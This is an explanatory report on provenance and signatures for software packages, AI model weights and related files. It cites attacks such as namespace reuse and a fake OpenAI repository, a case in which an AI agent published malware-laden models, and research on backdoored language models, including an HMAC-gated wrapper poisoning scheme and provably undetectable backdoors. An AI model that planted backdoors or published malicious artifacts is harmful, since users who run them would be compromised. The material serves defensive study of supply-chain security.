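# Integrity and trustworthiness in provenance for AI models, data and agent memory

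## What a valid signature proves and what it does not

Provenance is a record of where a digital object came from, who or what made it, and from which inputs. AI developers need such records because they make so little of a finished system themselves. A company that launches an AI agent may download the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from a public site, adapt the model with somebody else's dataset, run it on several hundred software packages that strangers maintain, and let the agent save notes that it will read weeks later. For ordinary software, *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites an industry estimate that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. An *artifact* is any digital object whose origin someone may want to check, such as a weight file, a package, an image or a memory entry.

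Provenance schemes offer tamper-evidence and authenticity. Tamper-evidence means that people can detect any change made after the record was created. Authenticity means that the artifact comes from the identity named as its source. Neither guarantees correctness, which means that the content is true, or that it does what it is meant to do and nothing harmful. Trustworthiness, which is good reason to rely on an artifact for a given use, requires both authenticity and correctness. People can easily mistake authenticity for correctness, and attackers have exploited this. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that in May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of the TanStack web-development packages with valid provenance.

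### One file from maker to user

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site for downloading Python packages, serves a demonstration archive named sampleproject-4.0.0.tar.gz. Its source code is in the GitHub repository pypa/sampleproject. The archive passes through a build machine, PyPI's storage and perhaps a company's cache before it reaches a user's laptop, and somebody could replace it at any of those points.

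The simplest defence is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and in practice any change to the file changes those characters. A user who has the right hash can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two. But if the right hash came from the same server as the file, an attacker who replaced one could replace the other. Kalu and Davis also point out that a checksum (a published hash) verifies a file's content but does not identify its publisher.

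A digital signature deals with this by using two linked keys, one that the maker keeps private and one that the maker publishes. A program computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. Someone who alters the file cannot produce a new signature that passes this check without the private key, but they can make their own pair of keys and sign with those. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Santa's signatures part 1* (2021) gives the example that anyone can sign a Christmas card as "Santa Claus", and anyone with a computer can likewise produce a mathematically valid signature. A user can therefore trust a signature only as far as they have grounds for linking the public key to a name.

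For a long time developers managed the link by hand. They guarded a private key for years and hoped that nobody stole it. Sigstore, a free public signing service that PyPI and several other package sites use, ties signatures to an online account instead. Its developers call this "keyless" signing, which is a little misleading, since there is a key and it just doesn't last long. For the sample archive the steps run roughly as follows, going by Sigstore's own overview and PyPI's *Security model and considerations*:

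1. An automated job on GitHub (a "workflow") builds the archive. GitHub issues the job an identity token, a short-lived credential which states that the bearer is a particular workflow in pypa/sampleproject.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys in memory and sends the public one, along with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks that GitHub really issued the token and that it has not expired. It then returns a certificate that binds the public key to the workflow's identity, and enters the certificate in a public log.
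4. The job uses the private key to sign an attestation, meaning a signed statement about an artifact. This one contains the archive's name and hash. The job can now throw the private key away.
5. Rekor, a second public log, records the signature and the time. The certificate soon expires, so a later user needs that time to confirm that the signing happened while it was valid.
6. The job uploads archive and attestation to PyPI, which compares the identity in the certificate with the "Trusted Publisher" that the project's owners registered beforehand.

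Both logs are transparency logs, public, append-only lists of signing events that outsiders can monitor. Such logs are usually built as Merkle trees. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single top value remains, which the operator signs. Changing an old entry would change the top value, and anyone who had kept an earlier top value could notice. Proving that an entry is in the list also takes little computation (about 30 hashes for a log of a billion entries). The weakness is that people have to check the log. If a thief obtains a certificate in someone's name, the log will contain it, but Sigstore's *Security model* leaves it to identity owners to look, and warns that misbehavior might go undetected if no third parties monitor the logs.

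To verify an archive, the user's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature against the certificate, checks the certificate against Fulcio's key, and looks for proof of both log entries. These checks would also succeed for an archive that an attacker had signed from their own account, so the user has to specify in advance whose signature would count. In an example from Sigstore's guide for end users, a user verifying the Java package ristretto names the signing service, the identity provider (GitHub) and the exact repository they expect, because "Verified OK" means little without those details. Rules about which signers to accept for which artifact make up a verification policy. The user needs to know the right signer to write one, so Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises projects to publish their signers' identities somewhere prominent. Often nobody checks signatures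 at all. When PyPI introduced attestations in late 2024, *Attestations*, a post by Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build them, acknowledged that the new standard did not even define a checking procedure for pip and uv, the usual installation tools.

### Four questions

Suppose the user does check, and the archive passes. There are four things the user might want to know:

1. Has the file changed since someone signed it?
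2. Who signed it?
3. Did the signer intend this content?
4. Is the content good?

A valid signature is about as strong evidence as computing can offer that a file has not changed since it was signed. Kalu and Davis argue that this check matters most for copies that leave the original site, such as those on mirrors, in corporate caches, or on disks carried into disconnected networks, because the site's access controls do not travel with the file. The signature does not rule out tampering before signing, however. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes how a compromised build machine can inject code during compilation while the source repository stays clean. If that machine then signs its output, a valid signature shows only that the output, including the injected code, has not changed since.

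A valid signature proves less about the signer than it seems to. PyPI tells users that it conveys "a proof of access to that identity while the package was built", and that they must still decide whether to trust that identity. Sigstore's *Threat Model* likewise says that the signer was able to log in under that identity at that time, but perhaps should not have been. The identity for the sample archive is a workflow in a repository, not a person, so anyone who can edit or trigger that workflow can sign as pypa/sampleproject.

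The public record of a software release may contain little that distinguishes an account's owner from a thief. In March 2026 an attacker took over an account on npm, the main JavaScript package site, belonging to the lead maintainer of the widely used library axios, and published two malicious versions. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares one of them, 0.30.4, with the maintainers' own 0.30.3. Both named the same account, and neither carried provenance. The account's e-mail address differed, but only because the attacker had changed it. npm also signs every release with its own key, so a release uploaded by a thief still gets a valid npm signature.

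Knowing that a signer had access to a particular identity is still useful, mainly for noticing when the identity changes. A user who has accepted pypa/sampleproject once can have software raise an alarm if the next release comes from a different identity, such as "pypa/evil-sampleproject" in PyPI's example, or has no attestation. This approach, called trust on first use, can catch a takeover in which the attacker can't use the usual signing identity.

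A valid signature does not prove that anyone intended to sign the content. A developer with malware on the build machine may sign something they have never seen, and an automated workflow signs whatever the build produced. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) describes a malicious version of CCleaner, a Windows cleanup utility, that carried a certificate that was valid at the time and was revoked only after the breach was discovered. Newer identity-based schemes have the same limitation. In *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, Mascellino (2026) reports on a compromised npm package whose trusted-publishing provenance was valid.

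A valid signature does not prove that the content is good, because honest signers make mistakes and some signers are dishonest. Good files can also have poor provenance. In 2023 the maintainers of semver, a JavaScript package with about a billion downloads a week, fixed a security flaw in their current version and released the fix with provenance. A month later a maintainer published the same fix for an older version by hand, without provenance. The installation tool pnpm has an optional setting that refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that this setting rejects the older version's fix as a possible takeover.

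### Earlier forms of the distinction

In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), the archival scholar Luciana Duranti distinguished two properties of records. A record is authentic when it is the document it purports to be. It is reliable when a reader can treat it as standing for the fact it describes, as an official does with a sound certificate of citizenship. Proving that a record is authentic does not change the reliability it had when it was made. Duranti therefore holds that an electronic message written under no particular procedure does not become reliable when a machine seals or time-stamps it.

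On this account, a record's reliability depends only on how complete its form is and how closely its creation was controlled. Duranti compares a memo that a manager signs and routes through the records office with one that the manager e-mails straight to an employee. Both are originals, but the reader should verify the contents of the e-mail before acting on them. Duranti complained that record-keepers of the time were buying seals and time stamps while presiding over "the sloppiest records creation ever in the history of record making". The remedy was to control how people make records as well as how they store them. Reliability in this sense gives a reason to presume that a record is correct, which a seal does not, but a competent clerk following every rule can still write down something false.

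Computer security came to the problem from the side of sabotage. Kenneth Biba, working on military computers that many users shared, set out a model in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) that concerns which sources may influence which data. Every running program *s* and every stored object *o* has an integrity level, written il(*s*) and il(*o*). The best-known version, the strict policy, has two main rules:

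- *s* may read *o* only if il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*);
- *s* may modify *o* only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*).

The writing rule stops a low-integrity program from directly overwriting higher-integrity data. The reading rule stops indirect attacks, which Biba compares to poisoning someone's food rather than stabbing them. Suppose a program *s* reads object A and then writes to object B. The reading rule gives il(*s*) ≤ il(A) and the writing rule gives il(B) ≤ il(*s*), so il(B) ≤ il(A). The same step repeats along a chain of any length, so material from a low-level source can never reach higher-level data.

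That result is strong, but the strict policy makes many objects unreadable to programs that might use them. Biba also considered a "low-water mark" policy, in which a program may read anything but its level then drops to the lowest level it has read: il′(*s*) = min(il(*s*), il(*o*)). Programs under this policy tend to lock themselves out of files they need to modify, and only a restart restores their access. Both policies take the levels as given. For Biba, integrity means keeping to a standard of behavior, whatever the quality of the standard, and the model assumes that some outside agency has already established that the system behaves properly. In such a scheme, a signature can be used to look up a file's source and hence its level, but somebody has to judge separately whether the source deserves that level.

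Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how far back that judgment may have to reach. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes a modification to a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into something a machine can run. The attack has three stages:

1. Thompson alters the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account. Anybody who read the compiler's source would spot this.
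2. So Thompson adds a second alteration, which recognizes when the compiler is compiling a new copy of *itself* and inserts both alterations into the copy.
3. Thompson compiles this version once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both alterations from the source.

From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program is clean, but every new compiler built from that source still contains the trap.

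In Thompson's scenario, the clean source and the doctored compiler could both have valid signatures, the compiler's from its genuine publisher. Rebuilding the software on a second machine and comparing hashes would not help if both machines used the same compiler, because both would produce the same bad file. Arko and Asad's Kettle goes further than most build systems by running the build inside a sealed-off area of the processor, where the hardware itself signs a record of the inputs and outputs. That record would still be accurate in Thompson's scenario, with the doctored compiler listed among the inputs. Arko and Asad acknowledge that their attestations establish provenance and the integrity of the build process but not the intent of the software. Thompson concluded that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software than any statement about it.

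### What checking does to the odds

Signature checks are still useful despite these limits. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000,000 downloads are malicious. In 80 of those, an attacker swapped the file after the maker signed it, and the other 20 were already malicious when signed. Without checks, a download has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. If everyone checks signatures, the 80 swapped files fail, which leaves 20 malicious files among 999,920, or about 1 in 50,000.

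The improvement is fivefold because good files always pass here and malicious ones pass 20% of the time, a rate that depends entirely on the mix of attacks. In general, if a share *q* of malicious files were already malicious when signed, a pass multiplies the user's risk by roughly *q*. The user therefore needs to know *q* to judge how reassuring a pass should be.

*q* will change, because attackers can see which attacks fail. If half of the 80 swappers steal access to the signing identity instead, checking removes 40 files, 60 get through, and the risk is about 1 in 16,700. If all 80 do so, the risk returns to 1 in 10,000, *q* equals 1, and a pass gives no information about whether a file is malicious. The risk could rise further, because a malicious official release reaches everyone who updates, whereas a swapped file on one mirror reaches only that mirror's users. If the swappers manage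 one malicious release, and 200 people download it before its removal, the total is 220 bad downloads, or about 1 in 4,500. However, stealing a project's signing identity is probably harder than tampering with a poorly run mirror, so some attackers would drop out, and abandoning the checks would bring the swaps back.

The calculation also assumes that good files never fail the check. If 1% of them did, there would be about 10,000 false alarms and 80 real ones, so a refused file would have less than a 1% chance of being malicious. People respond to that many false alarms by turning the check off. Of the 4,516 public projects that Santos-Grueiro found using pnpm's stricter setting, 37.1% had exempted some releases from it, and 994 had exempted that semver fix by its exact version number.

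There is little data on attackers at the source. Santos-Grueiro counted 4,229 malicious versions of established packages in npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. Attackers had published 119 of them, a little under 3%, through the project's own trusted publisher, and pnpm's rule flags none of those. The count covers versions over the whole period, so it doesn't show a trend or the number of victims. The share may be low mostly because attackers rarely needed to use the trusted publisher. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages had ever published a release with provenance or a trusted publisher, so for the rest, a malicious version with neither had no weaker evidence than earlier releases.

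Even when the rule flags a release, it looks easy to get around. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and included 41 malicious releases in total. pnpm's rule, or its equivalent on PyPI, flags 17 of the 41, but the attackers could have gotten 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence with the access they already had. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a much simpler precaution, a strict rule against installing anything less than a day old, would have kept out 36 of the 41, whatever their signatures, provided that someone else found the malware in the meantime.

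## How model weights are signed and verified

Signing a model works much like signing the sample Python archive, except that a model is usually a folder of files. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), the folder may hold weights, configuration, tokenizer files (which turn text into the numbers a model reads), custom code, datasets and deployment instructions. The weights are also far bigger than ordinary software. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, advises users to split weights into files of about 20 GB and refuses any file over 50 GB.

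The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) signs a list of file hashes, which avoids the problems of signing each file separately or signing the whole folder as one object. With separate signatures, somebody could combine the signed configuration of one version with the signed weights of another, and every signature would still pass. With a single signed object, a user who needs one file has to download and hash everything. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed OMS with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues announced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025).

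### From folder to signature

Going by Red Hat's account and the documentation of the signing library, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the steps are these:

1. **Hash the files.** The tool computes a hash of every file, with SHA-256 or an alternative called BLAKE2. It can split a very large file and hash the pieces separately.
2. **Build the manifest.** The manifest is a list of pairs, each with a file's path and its hash. The tool writes it as an "in-toto statement", a standard format for claims about software.
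3. **Sign the manifest.** The publisher can use Sigstore's short-lived keys, a certificate from a certificate authority, a certificate that the publisher issued itself, or a bare key.
4. **Package the signature.** The tool wraps the manifest and signature in one envelope and adds what a verifier will need, which is the public key or certificate and, with Sigstore, proof of the log entry. The result is a small separate file, such as model.sig, that sits beside the model and leaves the model's own files untouched.
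5. **Check it.** The user names the signer they expect. The tool checks that the signature belongs to that signer and fits the manifest, then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat demonstrates verification on granite-3.2-2b-instruct, a small IBM model. The command succeeds on the signed folder but fails with "Signature mismatch" after the user deletes one file, config.json.

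Because every file has its own hash, a user can also check only the files they need. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, points out in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that this helps when a site offers the same model in several formats. Two common formats are pickle, which can run code when a program opens it, and Safetensors, which is designed to hold only the numbers. A user of the Safetensors files doesn't need to hash the others.

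### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major model hub to offer model signing. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature covers the model from then until it reaches the user. CoSAI would like models to be signed at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the weights in between.

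The organization that signs a model may not be the one that trained it. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. Unless Meta has also signed them, users must trust NVIDIA that they match Meta's release.

IBM signs Granite models and tells users to expect the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service. IBM still calls the signing feature experimental.

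Nobody seems to have counted OMS signatures across the public model sites. The nearest figures are older and cover signed commits (recorded changes to a repository). *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) explains that outsiders could not properly check these signatures because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so they had to accept the site's own "verified" label.

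Verification lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports real adoption of signing by model producers, but says enforcement "remains manual" when serving systems download models, so somebody has to set it up. Tools for this exist, including one that Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. Conventional software has had signatures for much longer, but its packages are still poorly verified. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 popular package managers against a compromised repository, and only two verified every package they downloaded.

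Model hubs could verify signatures for their users. CoSAI wants hubs to do this after upload and suggests that they reject models whose signatures are invalid or incomplete. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* leaves users to choose between checking signatures themselves and trusting the hub. Trusting the hub doesn't protect users if the hub is compromised, since it could put a "signed" badge on any model. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model can therefore be true only for users who check for themselves.

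A related weakness in NVIDIA's instructions is that users download the model, its signature and the certificate used to check the signature from the same site, NGC, so someone who controlled the site could replace all three. A careful user would get the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel, and keep it.

Cloud companies' catalogs mostly apply different checks. Microsoft's catalog, for example, requires Hugging Face models to use Safetensors files, restricts their custom code and scans each one before import, according to *The Custody Envelope Threshold*. These precautions are sensible but don't establish who made the model.

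### Trusting a name

Most programs fetch a model by name, in the form Author/ModelName. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, 2025) reports that anyone can register an author's name on Hugging Face after the author deletes their account. An attacker can then recreate the old Author/ModelName, and every program that still fetches it will get the attacker's files.

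If the author left without transferring the model, those programs stop working until the attacker uploads a replacement under the old name, and somebody may notice. The attack is harder to notice if the author first transferred the model to a new owner, because Hugging Face then redirects the old name to the new one. The programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update their code. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect breaks and downloads switch to the attacker's version without interruption.

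Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogs still offered models whose author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face, and Google had marked those in its catalog as verified for deployment. For each catalog, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker's computer and takes commands. Deploying the models gave them access to the machines running them. On Google they reached a container with limited scope, while on Azure they gained the endpoint's permissions. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment.

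A signature check would have stopped these takeovers if the original author had signed the model and the catalog had required that author's identity. The attacker gets the name on Hugging Face but not the login used for the earlier signatures. Saraf and Balassiano recommend the simpler step of pinning the model, so that the program accepts only one exact commit. Pinning works for unsigned models too, but somebody has to approve each update, whereas a signature policy accepts new releases from the same signer. Signing identities can also change hands. If a defunct company signed with an e-mail address and let its web domain expire, the domain's next owner might be able to open an account under that address.

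In the second case, in May 2026, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, without using an abandoned name. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script, loader.py. The script printed fake training output, then called a function named _verify_checksum_integrity. Despite its name, the function did not verify anything. It turned off the security checks on web connections and fetched a command from a public page. On Windows, the end result was a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

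The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. So the number of real victims is unknown, but the repository's popularity was clearly no evidence of who had made the model.

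### Why any valid signature won't do

Checking the signature against OpenAI's signing identity would have exposed the fake, if OpenAI signed the real model and the user knew that identity. A check that accepted any valid signature would have missed it, because the attackers could have signed the whole repository, including loader.py, from their own account. Red Hat's demonstration shows that the signer doesn't have to be the model's developer. Whoever runs the command signs IBM's model, with foo@example.com as the placeholder for the signer's identity.

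The OMS tool requires users to name an identity and a login service when they check a Sigstore signature. This gives little protection against a malicious model if they copy the identity from the model's page, which the attacker wrote. Someone who mistook "Open-OSS" for OpenAI might also mistake a signature by "open-oss" for OpenAI's.

This mistake is even easier to make with bare keys and self-issued certificates, because the signature file contains the public key or certificate, and an attacker's signature will match the attacker's own key.

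The expected identity therefore has to come from somewhere other than the download. CoSAI tells users to check the signer against their organization's policy before verifying the files. It also expects them to trust an identity less if its signer is found to have made a false claim. This penalizes an established signer such as NVIDIA much more than someone with a new account, who has little trust to lose.

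### Files outside the signature

Even with the right signer, the user needs to know which files the manifest lists. OMS can cover a whole folder, but much of what shapes a model's behavior may sit outside that folder, or change after signing:

- A chat template arranges the user's messages and the developer's instructions into the single text that the model reads. Someone who edits it can slip an extra instruction into every conversation.
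- Configuration files contain settings, and some of them can tell the loading software to run code.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model. It often comes from a different publisher, so the base model's signature doesn't cover it.
- Loader code is the script or library that opens the files. It runs with the user's permissions whatever the weights contain.

Attackers already use configuration files this way. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a November 2026 case that the security company JFrog discovered. An AI agent published a fake Llama model whose config.json pointed the loader to malicious Python files. If a user had allowed custom code, those files would run before the loader read any weights. A second model from the same account had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging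 Face disabled the repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

Refusing custom code is a reliable defence only if the loader works properly. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

The weights a user runs may also differ from the signed ones. Many people run a quantized copy, which stores the numbers less precisely to save memory. Its bytes are different, so its hashes are too, and the original signature can't cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this gap. CoSAI says whoever makes the quantized copy should sign it as a new model, which means the user has to decide whether to trust one more signer.

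Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built an attack entirely out of the surrounding files. A *wrapper* is the code that prepares a model's prompts and formats its answers, and a metadata file holds the wrapper's settings. The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper *W* and puts two values in the metadata:

- *a* = HMAC*ₖ*(marker), a hash of the marker that only someone with the secret key *k* can compute;
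- *h* = SHA256(N(*W*)), a hash of the wrapper's text after a function N has removed comments and evened out the spacing.

Each time the model answers, the wrapper recomputes both values. If both match, it alters the answer; otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged. Anyone who reads the metadata finds only two meaningless strings, and the wrapper contains no readable trigger.

Arif and colleagues ran the attack on 15 models using harmless payloads, mainly a visible banner. The hidden condition worked as designed every time. On the five models in the main test, the payload succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases. It still succeeded in 75% to 82% when the defender signed the weights but not the wrapper or metadata. Signing probably did not cause the drop, since a signature on the weights cannot affect the wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to the display, parsing and filtering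 of outputs, and they list partial signing among the defences that do not block the attack.

Arif and colleagues also state that signing the entire release, including wrapper and metadata, and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack "by construction". This holds if an honest publisher signs the release before the attacker changes the files. But the attacker they describe is a malicious developer who re-uploads a benign model with a doctored wrapper, and that developer could sign the whole doctored bundle. The bundle would pass verification unless the user required the original publisher's signature. They add that whole-release signing is rare on open model hubs because people treat templates and configuration as things to edit.

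This version of the attack is also limited by its secret key, which is not in the published files. The machine that runs the wrapper must get the key some other way, such as through an environment variable, so an attacker who can only upload files could not activate the attack. Versions without a key also worked in the tests, but they are easier for a scanner or a reader to spot.

### The cost of hashing large models

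To verify a model, a computer has to read every byte of it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash method, for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is about 8.6 GB. At that rate, NVIDIA's 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1 would take between six and seven minutes. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the slowest hash method and no parallel hashing of files.

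Gan and Ghodsi want a check every time a model loads, because insiders can alter files already in storage. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. A check that takes a few minutes is no great burden after a download, but it would delay a company each time it starts new copies of a model to meet rising demand.

Ordinary hashing is slow partly because it processes blocks of data in order, with each result feeding into the next. Sentry runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which can do thousands of calculations at once. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and combines the results in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use.

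Sentry's fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the highest figure coming from a hash method called SHA-3. With the more common SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, it was at most about 30 times as fast on the main test GPU and 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-center GPU. For GPT2-XL, it needed only 54 MB of extra memory, while a simpler design that first copied the weights into one continuous block needed an extra 8.6 GB.

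Sentry can check training data as well. Training programs shuffle their data, which is awkward for a hash that depends on order, so Sentry uses a *lattice hash*, which adds up the hashes of the individual items. For two sets with no items in common,

LtHash(*S*₁) + LtHash(*S*₂) = LtHash(*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂),

and the total comes out the same in any order. In a test on small images in batches of 32, checking took up 13% of the data-processing time, compared with 41% on an ordinary processor.

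These results may not hold for today's models, because the largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and many current ones are hundreds of times bigger and spread over several GPUs. Sentry also supports only NVIDIA hardware. More importantly, its model check covers the weights once they are in GPU memory, but not templates or configuration, and any malicious loader code has already run by then. Sentry would therefore work best as a second check, after an OMS check of the whole folder.

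### Signing claims as well as files

CoSAI wants makers to sign much more than hashes. It sorts the possible statements into three categories:

| Claim | Form | What a valid signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this hash, according to A | Whether the model was sound when A signed it |
| Provenance | Model X came from process P with inputs I, according to A | Whether A's account is complete and the inputs were sound |
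| Property | Model X has property P, according to A | Whether the property is real, and whether it matters for the user's purpose |

A property might be a benchmark score. Makers could also sign the model card, which describes a model and its intended uses. Maruseac and colleagues also list training data sources, the hardware used and compliance information as future contents.

Someone who fine-tunes a signed model would sign the result and link it to the original, so that users could trace its lineage. A company could then use software to reject any model trained on a dataset the company distrusts. If a model turned out to be biased, auditors could use its lineage to look for the data or training step responsible.

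CoSAI expects organizations to start by signing each model as a sealed object, then link the signatures of related models, and finally attach detailed claims that software can compare with a policy. In 2025, OMS supported the first step. The format had room for extra fields, but Maruseac and colleagues and CoSAI both described wider support as future work. The chains of signatures will also have gaps, because some base models were never signed by their makers.

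Signed claims about a model would be harder for its maker to deny later, but they could still be false. CoSAI goes too far when it writes that consumers "can believe the information" if they trust the signer and the signature is valid, because an honest laboratory can sign an accurate score on a poor test. Elsewhere, CoSAI concedes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

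When Google launched the signing library in April 2025, it similarly claimed that signing guarantees each user can trust the model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised. Even that condition is too weak, because training on poisoned data can put a backdoor in the weights before they are first hashed, even on a perfectly secure cluster.

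## Hidden behavior in correctly signed models

A backdoor is hidden behavior in a model or program that appears only under conditions set by whoever planted it. If the weights already contain a backdoor when the publisher signs them, each later check confirms only that the weights, including the backdoor, haven't changed since signing. The publisher may have planted it, or may have introduced it unknowingly by training on corrupted data or starting from a base model that somebody else had tampered with.

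Researchers have planted many such backdoors in experiments, but there seem to be no confirmed cases outside the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, found no publicly documented case of a learned backdoor in a released model that was confirmed by forensic work. The roughly 100 harmful models that JFrog reported on Hugging Face carried ordinary malicious code rather than learned backdoors. The lack of confirmed cases means either that learned backdoors are rare or that nobody has a good way to find them.

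### Why nobody can read weights like source code

An expert who distrusts a program can read its source code, or disassemble the machine code and read the instructions. Thompson's doctored compiler defeats the first method but not, in principle, the second. Neither method works on a model's weights, because nobody wrote them. The closest equivalent to their source code is the training data, the training program and the random numbers it used, but reading all of that wouldn't tell an expert what the model had learned.

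A backdoor can also involve very few parameters. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters, or roughly 5,600. This was enough to make the model produce a chosen word in response to a trigger, though the model file contained no explicit rule for doing so.

A backdoor can also share components with a model's ordinary abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models of 1 to 24 billion parameters that switch language when the input contains a trigger planted during pre-training. It compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The two lists shared about three to six heads, depending on the model, so removing the heads involved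 in the trigger would also damage ordinary abilities.

Tools for looking inside models can detect triggers, at least when the researcher knows what to look for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, on models with known language-switching triggers. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But those features did not necessarily control the behavior, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to compare.

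### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a customer who orders a model from an outside firm could ever rule out a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays a firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests it on held-out data and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key, which it can use to work out a very slight change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. The firm can then sell these changes to applicants.

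The formal definition compares two training procedures. The honest one outputs a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest one outputs a classifier *h̃* and a key, and anyone with the key can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ such that *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

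The strength of the result depends on how much access the tester has to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to backdoor any classifier by building a digital signature scheme into it. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers, and who lacks the key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that software signing already relies on.

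A tester who can read the weights might notice the added machinery. Against that tester, the proofs cover only two cases, a classical method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both cases, the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in its choice of random numbers. To detect this, the tester would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. For random Fourier features these are lattice problems, and for the networks the problem is finding a planted clique (a hidden cluster in a random graph).

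A provenance record stating that the firm ran the right program on the right data wouldn't reveal these backdoors, because it would be true of the backdoored models too. To rule them out, the customer would have to supply the random numbers or verify how the firm drew them. Even that works only if the customer has specified the whole training method, which is possible when just renting computers but not when paying for expertise.

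Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result for readable weights to deep networks and strengthened it. Even a tester with unlimited computing power and a full copy of the weights could do little better than guess whether a network had a backdoor. Their backdoor does the opposite of the bank's, making two clearly different inputs produce almost the same output.

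The networks they cover have the form F(*x*) = *g*(A*x*). The matrix A is the first layer, which compresses an input of *n* numbers to *m* numbers, and *g* is the rest of the network. The dishonest trainer ends up with an A and a secret vector *z*, made up of +1s and −1s, for which A*z* is almost zero. For any input *x*, therefore,

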